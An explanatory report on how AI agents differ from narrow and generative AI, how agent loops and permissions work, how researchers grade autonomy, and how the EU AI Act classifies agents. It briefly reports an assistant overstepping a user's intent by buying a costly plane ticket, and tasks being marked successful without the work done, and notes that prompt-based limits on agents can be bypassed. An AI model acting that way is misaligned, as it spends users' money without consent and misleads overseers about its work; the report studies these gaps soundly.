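# Narrow, generative and agentic AI: how the categories are drawn, and what agents change for oversight and liability

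## The three labels and how an AI agent works

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers software that uses data or encoded knowledge to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content. People who build, buy and regulate it commonly sort it into three groups. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as scoring loan applications or playing chess. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Tools are software that a model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a payment system. Systems made of one or more agents are usually called agentic AI.

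Regulators have recently begun to write about agents separately. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published a report on them. In March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) took comments from more than sixty companies and in May issued an expanded version of its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA worries that agents can reach sensitive data and change their environment, for instance by updating a customer database or making a payment, while continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

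### What each label describes

The three labels fit real systems better as descriptions of separate properties than as stages of progress. "Narrow" describes how wide a range of tasks a system handles, "generative" what it produces, and "agentic" whether it acts on its surroundings. The names do suggest a progression ending with agents, and IMDA presents agentic AI as the next stage of the technology.

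"Narrow" describes a system's range, and its opposite is "general". An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines narrow AI as focused on defined tasks that address a specific problem, and general AI as able to handle a broad range of tasks at a satisfactory level. "Generative" describes output, whatever the system's range, so a program that only composes birthday verses is both narrow and generative. "Agentic" concerns effects, and the idea behind it is older than the current excitement. The standard, published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, has an entry for AI agents, but its list of AI terms has none for generative AI.

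A single system can carry several labels. Most of the agents now spreading through business run on a general-purpose model, which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies use to build their own systems. The ICO describes agentic AI as the capabilities of generative AI combined with additional tools. If a company confines such an agent to billing complaints, the system is narrow because it does one job, generative because of the model it runs on, and agentic because it can take actions.

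New York City (2025) built this overlap into its typology of AI for city agencies. Officials record a system's purpose, kind of computation, autonomy and several other properties side by side, rather than assigning it a single type. One of the city's examples is a very narrow program that scans vendors' invoices, labels each one "accepted" or "rejected", and automatically pays the accepted ones with public money. Another system rates customer service staff from their supervisors' written reports. The city classes it as fully autonomous because the rating alone determines merit raises and neither the staff nor the agency can dispute it. A customer service chatbot gets the lowest grade of autonomy, "informative", because it only supplies text.

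Acting, then, is not peculiar to agents. What the invoice program lacks is any choice of route: it makes one judgement, and one fixed action follows. An agent picks its next action in the light of what the last one brought back. (The ISO/IEC definition of an agent, an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, is loose enough to take in both.)

### A late parcel, handled three ways

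Suppose a customer emails an online shop to say that a parcel is late. A narrow classifier reads the email and labels it "late delivery", which puts it in the right clerk's queue. A generative model drafts a reply. The clerk reads the draft, corrects a date, decides whether to give the customer a refund, and sends the reply. An agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, pays it and writes to the customer.

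The three can make similar mistakes with very different results. A wrong label wastes a minute for somebody in the wrong department. If the drafting model invents a promise of a full refund, the clerk has a chance to delete it. If the agent picks the wrong order, the money may be gone before anybody at the shop has read anything.

Agentic products are on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a service that provides companies with AI agents that verify customers, look up their accounts, apply company policy, take approved actions and pass hard cases to staff. Each company sets what its agents may do and when they need approval. Presence resolves 75% of incoming issues on OpenAI's own English-language support line without human help.

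### The loop

At the centre of the shop's agent sits the same sort of language model that drafted the clerk's reply, and it still only produces text. The program around the model, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and it carries over to the parcel with little change:

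1. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the customer's email. This gives the model its goal.
2. The model generates a plan: find the order, check the tracking, apply the refund policy, reply.
3. In place of an answer, the model produces a request, in a set format, to run the order-lookup tool with this customer's order number.
4. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the end of the prompt. The parcel left the warehouse nine days ago, and the courier has not scanned it since the second day.
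5. The model processes the lengthened prompt and revises the plan. A new delivery date no longer makes sense, so it requests the refund tool, and after that the email tool. Each request sends the harness round again.
6. The model produces a message with no tool request in it. The harness treats this as the end of the turn and hands control back.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and may end the turn with a question for the user instead of a result. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. The agent does not know the limit, so it stops and asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

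The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not it has reached the goal. Anthropic warns that a scheduled task in Claude Code, its coding agent, is marked as succeeded if the run ended without a reported failure, and that only the transcript shows whether the work got done. An early mistake can also affect later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent hallucinates an inventory figure early in a supply-chain task, then orders far too much or too little because every later step relies on the false number.

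### Instructions, memory, tools and permissions

Four parts of the set-up determine what the loop can do. Instructions define the agent's role and limits. The shop might supply a fixed procedure for late parcels or tell the agent to use its judgement. This choice strongly affects the agent's autonomy, which is how far it decides its own steps without human direction or approval.

Codex provides the model's memory by sending it the conversation so far with every request, including earlier tool calls and their results. That history has to fit within the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. When it grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Some agents also have long-term storage, which could let the shop's agent retrieve a record of the same customer's complaint from March. IMDA counts such storage as an added risk whenever the agent handles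 personal data.

An agent's tools determine what it can do. If the parcel agent can only read the order database, it can report on a delivery but do little harm to the records. If it also has write access and a payment tool, it can cancel orders and spend money. IMDA calls the range of actions available to an agent its action-space and distinguishes this from autonomy because the two vary independently. An agent may plan freely but be unable to change anything, or it may follow a rigid script that includes making a bank transfer. "Computer use" agents have the widest action-space because they operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, and so can do anything a person could do at the same computer.

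Permissions determine which requests the harness carries out immediately, which it holds for a person to approve, and which it refuses. Users of Anthropic's products can set permissions for each action, for example letting the agent read a calendar freely but requiring consent before it sends an invitation. The shop could allow refunds under £50 automatically and hold larger ones for a clerk. A step where the agent must wait for someone's consent is called an approval point.

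A sentence in the prompt telling the agent to ask first is only more text for the model to process, and IMDA warns that such limits "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". It advises companies to enforce human approval in the surrounding system where they can. Even those controls may not cover every tool. The sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, applies to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, but Bolin points out that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A shop that adds an outside payment service to its agent therefore cannot assume that the agent's restrictions apply to that service.

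### Three meanings of "acting without prompts"

People often say that agents act without prompts, which can mean any of three things. Most commonly, it means that an agent takes many steps after one instruction, as when a customer sends one message and the agent makes a dozen tool calls. The customer made the request fairly recently and can usually still interrupt the work. The difficulty is the number of steps. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out approval requests when a task needs dozens of them, so its Plan Mode asks the user to approve the whole plan at the start.

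An agent can also start on a schedule or in response to an event. The shop might have one find parcels more than a week overdue every night and refund them before anyone complains. A person wrote that instruction, perhaps months earlier, and is asleep when the agent carries it out. In Anthropic's scheduled tasks, the stored prompt counts as the agent's assignment but not as live input from the user, and it cannot serve as consent to anything the agent does during the run. By default, a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, although some actions still pause the run until a person answers. Whatever the agent does through linked accounts appears under the user's name, so colleagues who receive a message from the agent see it as coming from a person.

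In the remaining case, the instruction comes from another agent. A supervising agent at the shop might receive all complaints and call a specialist refund agent as if it were a tool. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for coordinated groups like this and uses "AI agent" for a single system. Groups can fail in ways that single agents don't. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents follow their instructions, but the customer is promised a refund that the shop then refuses to pay.

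In all three situations, a person set the goal at some point. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines "autonomy" as a system's ability to change its own goal or domain of use without outside control, and none of the three situations needs that ability. By this definition, the parcel agent is automated rather than autonomous. The everyday sense of "autonomy" requires much less, and IMDA's usage is close to it.

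### Who is involved, and who pays

Arguments about responsibility for agents involve four parties. The developer makes the model or system, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it tasks. A third party is someone affected by the agent's action who did not build, deploy or instruct it. There may be more than one developer, since one company can supply the model and another the customer service product built on it. In the parcel example, a software company is the developer, the shop is the deployer and the customer who wrote in is the user. If the agent calls the payment tool with a wrong card number and makes a charge instead of a refund, the third party is the stranger whose account is charged and whose rent payment bounces as a result.

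Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people understand, approve, correct or stop what a system does. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and it comes in two main forms. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The stranger would have to show, for instance, that the shop let the agent charge cards without checking the number against the order. Strict liability is liability without fault, so the shop would owe her compensation even if it had taken every sensible precaution.

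None of this vocabulary is new, and the CMA applies existing law to agents. A business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The comparison with an employee makes clear that the business must answer to its customers, but leaves open how it should supervise an agent that can take hundreds of steps in one turn, and how the business and the developer should divide the costs.

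IMDA takes a middle position. It regards the underlying risks as familiar and the existing principles of transparency, accountability and fairness as still valid, but holds that agents require new practices to apply those principles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that the technical mechanisms of agentic AI are outpacing legal frameworks around the world. *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the doubt on that side as whether frameworks designed for human decision-makers can apply coherently to machines that operate with significant independence. For the shop, the practical question is whether software that pays refunds without waiting for a clerk needs different rules or only a stricter use of the existing ones.

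## How researchers define and grade agency

A rule for AI agents has to specify which systems it covers, and computer scientists were debating what an agent is long before agents were sold commercially. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) traces the word's use in AI back to a 1973 paper and describes how it spread rapidly in the 1990s and took on more meanings. In 1995, researchers Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings already feared that "agent" might become a "noise term".

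### Definitions wide enough for a thermostat

The best-known definition comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. Their definition covers anything that one can regard as sensing its environment and using effectors, such as motors, to act on it. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out that this definition depends heavily on what counts as an environment, as sensing and as acting. If typed text is an environment and printing a result is an action, every program is an agent. Franklin and Graesser wanted a narrower definition that would separate agents from ordinary software.

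Franklin and Graesser's own definition adds time and purpose. An agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A program that prints payslips doesn't meet this definition, because the payslips it prints don't alter next month's figures. A thermostat does, because it measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on, and then measures the room it has warmed. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result and put the thermostat at the bottom of a range with humans at the top.

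Such breadth is harmless in a textbook, but a law that used either definition would impose the same duties on a heating control and on software that pays refunds. Legislators could exempt trivial systems, but they would need a further test to identify them, and that test, rather than the definition, would decide which systems the law covers.

Companies that sell agents also define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Software that pays refunds by a fixed script might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent think this looseness also confuses users. They cite a study in which some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some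 hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. That confusion may have other causes, since a product can confuse its users even when its maker defines the word carefully.

### Criteria written with harm in mind

Governance researchers now mostly define agency by listing properties that a system can have more or less of, rather than by drawing a boundary. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four. Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal without being given instructions for doing so. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if built for a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another or are made over a long time horizon. The online shop's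 refund agent has some of each property. Nobody lists its steps, and no clerk handles the refund between its decision and the payment. It works towards closing the complaint, and its refund decision depends on what the tracking showed.

Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot may run for long stretches without an operator, but it stays inside the factory and affects only the product it is making, so they consider it autonomous but not agentic.

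One objection to this vocabulary is that companies could use it to blame the agent. Chan and colleagues answer that agency and responsibility are separate, just as an employer who hires negligently can be liable for the harm an employee does. They use this vocabulary because they reject the idea that designers fully control what their software does. A developer who specifies a task and leaves the method open cannot foresee every step, even if the software has no bugs. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalogue of agent products, draws on the same four properties.

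Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define "agenticness" in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023. The four components of agenticness are the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments in which it can achieve them, its ability to adapt to surprises, and how reliably it works with little supervision. They treat agenticness as a matter of degree and see no clear line between agents and a model such as GPT-4.

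None of the components on Shavit and colleagues' list directly measures whether a system can move money, which is an odd gap for a regulator. Chan and colleagues' "directness of impact" does measure this. On Shavit and colleagues' list, a program that plays every board game expertly scores higher for environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, though neither can hurt anybody. The range of a system's goals also counts towards the first component, although they say elsewhere that agenticness is distinct from generality.

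### Four dimensions and four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions, starting with Russell and Norvig's, and settle on four dimensions of agency, each graded from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Its grades come from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At grade 2 a person must stay ready to take over at any time, at grade 4 the system handles everything in certain circumstances, and at grade 5 it needs no oversight. Goal complexity ranges from a single aim that the system pursues directly, through goals that it must split into subgoals and balance against each other, to goals that it generates itself. Generality ranges from one task, such as a single game, to every cognitive task that humans can do.

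Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy, an agent's power to change its environment, by how much the agent can alter and whether the environment is simulated, "mediated" or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who act on its output. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one. An agent with comprehensive control scores 3, 4 and 5 respectively. A system that can only observe scores 0 in all three.

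They then grade four systems: Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5; Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as web browser control; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
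| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system can be narrow but highly autonomous, or general but barely agentic. A Waymo is narrow because it only drives, yet it has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four. It chooses its route, reacts to traffic and weighs speed against safety without a human driver. ChatGPT-3.5 can translate, give advice and write code, but none of this has any effect until a person acts on the answer. A regulator who treated generality as the warning sign would focus on ChatGPT-3.5 and overlook the more autonomous Waymo.

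Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same generality as ChatGPT-3.5 and a higher grade on everything else. The difference comes partly from the newer model's better reasoning and partly from its tools, but the table cannot show how much comes from each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a single model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, so they recommend reassessing agents for each deployment. In the shop's case, the grade applies to the refund agent with its payment tool and £50 limit, so the company that supplied the model could not work it out in advance.

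Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the grades using their own judgement, and they call for more work on measuring the dimensions consistently. AlphaGo's grade for efficacy shows how debatable these judgements can be. A system with comprehensive control of a simulated world gets a 3, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with "complete mastery" of its domain, but they give it a 1 because it cannot change the rules of Go.

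A refund is even harder to classify. The agent that pays it is not in a simulation, handles no physical object and does not wait for a person to act, so it fits none of the three kinds of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same difficulty with Claude, which they describe as working mainly in a mediated environment but also able to act more directly through other software. The scheme has no proper category for changing records and moving money, which businesses want agents to do.

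### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade only autonomy, based on what is left for the user to do. They keep the same model, tools and computer at all five levels to show that nothing else has to change. The user also makes the same request at each level, which is to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

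1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and offers to complete lines of code.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and the two divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads, for instance on which part of the literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take control of its work.
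4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. The agent makes the other decisions, including which data to analyse.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency stop. The agent produces the whole report alone.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a choice developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense depends heavily on the agent's tools, much like IMDA's action-space. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could therefore run unsupervised all day with high autonomy but little agency.

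The claim holds well for limiting autonomy, since a developer can add approval points to even the most capable agent. It holds less well for increasing autonomy, because removing the approval points from a poor agent leaves it unchecked but no more capable. Feng and colleagues themselves limit autonomy for less capable agents to simple, well-defined tasks.

Their proposed test for autonomy also mixes the two properties. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then tries again with increasing help from a standby user until it reaches a required score. Its level depends on how much help it needed. But if an agent drops from level 5 to level 3 because it keeps getting the answers wrong, the drop shows a lack of skill and very little about how its developer designed it.

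Feng and colleagues want an outside body to issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A developer who added a tool that can change a database would have to renew the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts all five autonomy levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment.

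Researchers disagree about how closely danger follows these levels. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users cede control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also regard full autonomy as undesirable, except for a system with limited capabilities, reliable alignment and fully contained effects. Feng and colleagues think level 5 can be appropriate in closed environments, or where a user's interference would make the result worse.

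Feng and colleagues also give an example that counts against judging an agent's danger by its level alone. In it, a level 5 agent can earn money entirely on its own, while a level 4 agent can do so after a single click of approval. They judge the two agents' risks to be similar.

### The OECD's survey and the quarrel over "agentic AI"

The most official attempt to clarify the terms comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) surveys existing definitions and compares them with its own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's trade press account, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources in the survey mention objectives and outputs (for agents, usually actions), and most mention autonomy. The sources often but not always mention influence on the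 environment and adaptiveness, and only four mention data or input.

These definitions agree less than they seem to. A thermostat has the three most common features, since it has an objective, produces an output and works without a person. Franklin and Graesser had the same problem in 1996. The OECD deals with it by distinguishing autonomy, which is acting without direct human involvement, from agency, which requires a system to form goals independently, reason over long periods and adapt its strategy. Under these definitions, a thermostat has autonomy but not agency. The same may be true of the shop's refund agent, which follows a goal that somebody else gave it. Feng and colleagues use "agency" in a quite different sense, so a drafter who took one definition from each paper would end up with definitions that don't make sense together.

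The survey's four grades of "action autonomy" are easier to apply. The system either only recommends an action, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no person involved. The third grade falls somewhere between Feng and colleagues' approver and observer roles, and it suits a shop that wants refunds to go out after an hour unless a clerk objects.

The OECD separates single "AI agents" from "agentic AI", its term for coordinated groups. Inria (2026), France's national research institute for computing, lends this some support by listing orchestrated collaboration between agents among the main characteristics of agentic AI. *Mind the Gap* criticises a similar distinction drawn by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and its argument applies equally to the OECD's. The paper argues that a single model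 with tools and a goal can already carry out many steps by itself, so coordination is an advanced feature of some agentic systems and a poor test of which systems are agentic. A rule that used the term only for groups would leave out single agents that already carry the risk.

The objection is persuasive about risk. A lone agent that refunds the wrong order does the same damage as a supervising agent that delegates the refund to a specialist. Groups of agents can also fail in ways a single agent can't, and those failures may deserve their own rules. But the OECD says only that agentic AI "generally refers to" such groups, and it attaches no duty to the label. The wording would start to matter if a legislature copied it into a statute.

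### A category or a scale

*Mind the Gap* objects more broadly that autonomy does not come in levels. A program either runs a model once and returns the output, or runs it in a loop with tools, as the parcel agent's harness does. On this view, the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text, while a small, old model in a loop has plenty if it can write to a database. Lawyers might well welcome this test, because an inspector could get a yes-or-no answer by checking the code for a loop.

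Drawing the line at the loop groups together systems with very different powers. An agent that loops through an order database and can only read it would count, and so would one that can empty the shop's bank account. New York's invoice program, which pays out public money after one fixed judgement, would not. If the shop required approval before every action, the loop and the classification would stay the same. *Mind the Gap* also has difficulty avoiding matters of degree. It describes the small model in a loop as "highly agentic", its proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", and the permissions it wants regulators to examine can be broad or tight.

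The weakness of scales is that they rank systems without setting the point at which a duty begins. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at grade 1 of autonomy, while one at grade 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Someone still has to decide what grades 2 and 3 require. That decision is harder because their scale has four dimensions, and systems with the same autonomy grade can differ in what they are able to do. AlphaGo and Claude with tools both get a 3 for autonomy, for example, although only Claude can send an email.

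Bent tries to combine the two approaches. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a lasting and observable way, pursue goals through planning over several steps, and keep some record of the state of its environment between interactions. Bent grades the systems that qualify as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. Simple chatbots and basic classifiers do not qualify. A language model with tools may qualify, depending on how its builders connected them.

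Some researchers prefer a loose definition because a strict one might exclude promising work. Bent replies that the word is now so loose that it obstructs research, and that researchers can adopt the scheme where they find it useful, without anyone enforcing it. Voluntary adoption suits researchers, but a regulator has to enforce its definition, and Bent's entry test gives some strange results. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because it remembers its map, plans a route and returns to its charger. Static expert systems, which apply stored rules to questions in one field, do not qualify, partly because they cannot learn. Yet learning is not an entry condition, and the vacuum cleaner cannot learn from experience either. New York's invoice program would presumably fail too, since it plans nothing, so a regulator with powers over "agents" in Bent's sense could not inspect the program's payments,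 even though it could inspect the vacuum cleaner.

A scale therefore describes risk better than a category does, because how much an agent can change and how closely people supervise it both vary by degree, even when the loop stays the same. The category is still useful because the loop is a reasonable sign that someone should keep logs and test whole runs instead of single answers. A developer cannot list in advance the actions of a program that picks each one after seeing the result of the last. How strict those duties are should depend on where the system falls on the scales. Similarly, the OECD suggests that future typologies distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, area of use and scale of impact.

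### What definitions cannot settle

A definition of agency cannot establish how often agents go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion about risk on earlier literature and on how companies market their products. This gives a reason to expect more harm when people hand over control, but it does not provide an accident rate or show how much a particular safeguard would reduce it. Approval points raise the same difficulty, because an approver can prevent harm only by reading what she approves. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems at the approver level. Only an experiment or a record of real use can show whether approvers keep reading after the fortieth request.

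Grading an agent's autonomy, however exactly, does not settle who should pay for its mistakes. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made the assistant more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let the assistant buy anything, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

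## How laws and official frameworks classify agents

A law can cover AI agents without defining them if something else triggers its duties. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mainly bases duties on the use for which a company sells a system. China's government has defined agents and proposes to sort the decisions they make. Singapore's guidance grades an agent by what it can do, how freely it decides and whether anyone can undo the result. The online shop's refund agent may face strict rules, light rules or none, depending on what triggers them.

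### The AI Act and intended purpose

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to a "high-risk" class. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside body's approval under certain EU product safety rules, such as those for toys or aviation. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. "Provider" is the Act's word for the company that puts a system on the market, usually its developer.

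According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It does not include misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

This suits narrow systems. A company that sells a program for ranking CVs knows before the first sale how customers will use it, and can test it for that use. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, register the system in a public database and monitor it after sale. They must also design it so that people can oversee it.

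A general-purpose model has no single use to assess. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers added separate rules for such models late in the negotiations. These rules depend on what a model can do, and the strictest apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations or designated by the Commission.

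A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how those providers can comply. They must assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for testing the model with tools, so a tester might run it as an agent through a long task instead of asking it single questions. It lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. The rules for models therefore address agents more explicitly than the older rules for systems do.

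An agent that runs on another company's model falls under both sets of rules. In the parcel example, the model company is responsible for the model and the software company for the agent. If the agent is high-risk, the shop also has duties as the deployer, though fewer of them.

### Whether an action is an "output"

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short answer on its AI Act help desk, the European Commission says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, so they are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

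The EU AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to agents. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that deal with people or generate content. An agent's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the European Commission designates the underlying model as a systemic risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

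Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A refund is arguably none of these, so on a strict reading the definition covers the shop's drafting tool, which writes a letter, but not the refund that the agent pays.

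Nannini and colleagues reply that an agent satisfies every element of the definition. The definition allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and includes outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. They read the second clause as describing exactly what separates an agent from a model that only writes text.

The way the loop works supports them. When the agent's model generates a request to run the refund tool, the request is content, and it also reflects a decision to give a refund, which the harness then carries out. The words "such as" also show that the four kinds of output are examples. Lagodinsky's objection would be stronger if the list were closed, or if an agent acted without generating a request.

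Settling the point in the Commission's favour changes less than it seems to, because most duties apply only to high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues sort common business agents by what they do and which rules that triggers. Four of their nine categories show the pattern:

| Agent | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, pays refunds, replies to customers | Transparency duties; high-risk if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
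| Recruitment | Ranks CVs, books interviews, drafts rejections | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Transparency duties |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |

The Act treats a recruitment agent as high-risk even if it only ranks candidates and cannot send an email, while the refund agent can spend the shop's money overnight and not be classed as high-risk. The difference reflects the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant may lose a livelihood without ever learning why, whereas a customer who gets no refund knows it and can complain. Excluding the coding agent is harder to justify on those grounds, because it may be able to delete a company's live database. The high-risk test still depends on what the provider says the agent is for.

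### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026. The most important passage for agents concerns products with no fixed use. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

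Suppose a company sells an agent for "any office task". Somebody will ask it to rank job applicants, so under the draft it is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. The company can avoid this by clearly excluding recruitment in all its materials. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the passage as "much-needed clarity", because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class simply by describing its product differently.

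The exclusion also affects customers. A customer who puts a system not classed as high-risk to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under an amendment the EU adopted in June 2026, the original company must then help, for example by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty to help does not apply if the original company clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A well-drafted exclusion could therefore keep an agent out of the high-risk class and leave a customer who ignores it to meet the provider's duties alone, with less knowledge of the model than anyone else involved.

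According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the draft guidelines also treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, or if they are agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank might use one agent to collect an applicant's payslips, a second to calculate a score and a third to draft the answer. The first and third look like clerical help, but together the three decide who gets a loan. The OECD's distinction between single agents and coordinated groups is therefore unimportant for classification, because a provider gains nothing by splitting the work.

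Human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class either. According to Arthur Cox, the draft's reasoning is that a person's presence cannot change the purpose or the area for which the provider intends the system. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also take a system out of the class. Wilson Sonsini notes, however, that human involvement can indicate that an exemption applies. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A tool that arranges the information in CVs so that a recruiter can search them may qualify, but one that ranks the applicants is high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

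None of this is binding. The European Commission points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The May text is also only a consultation draft. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

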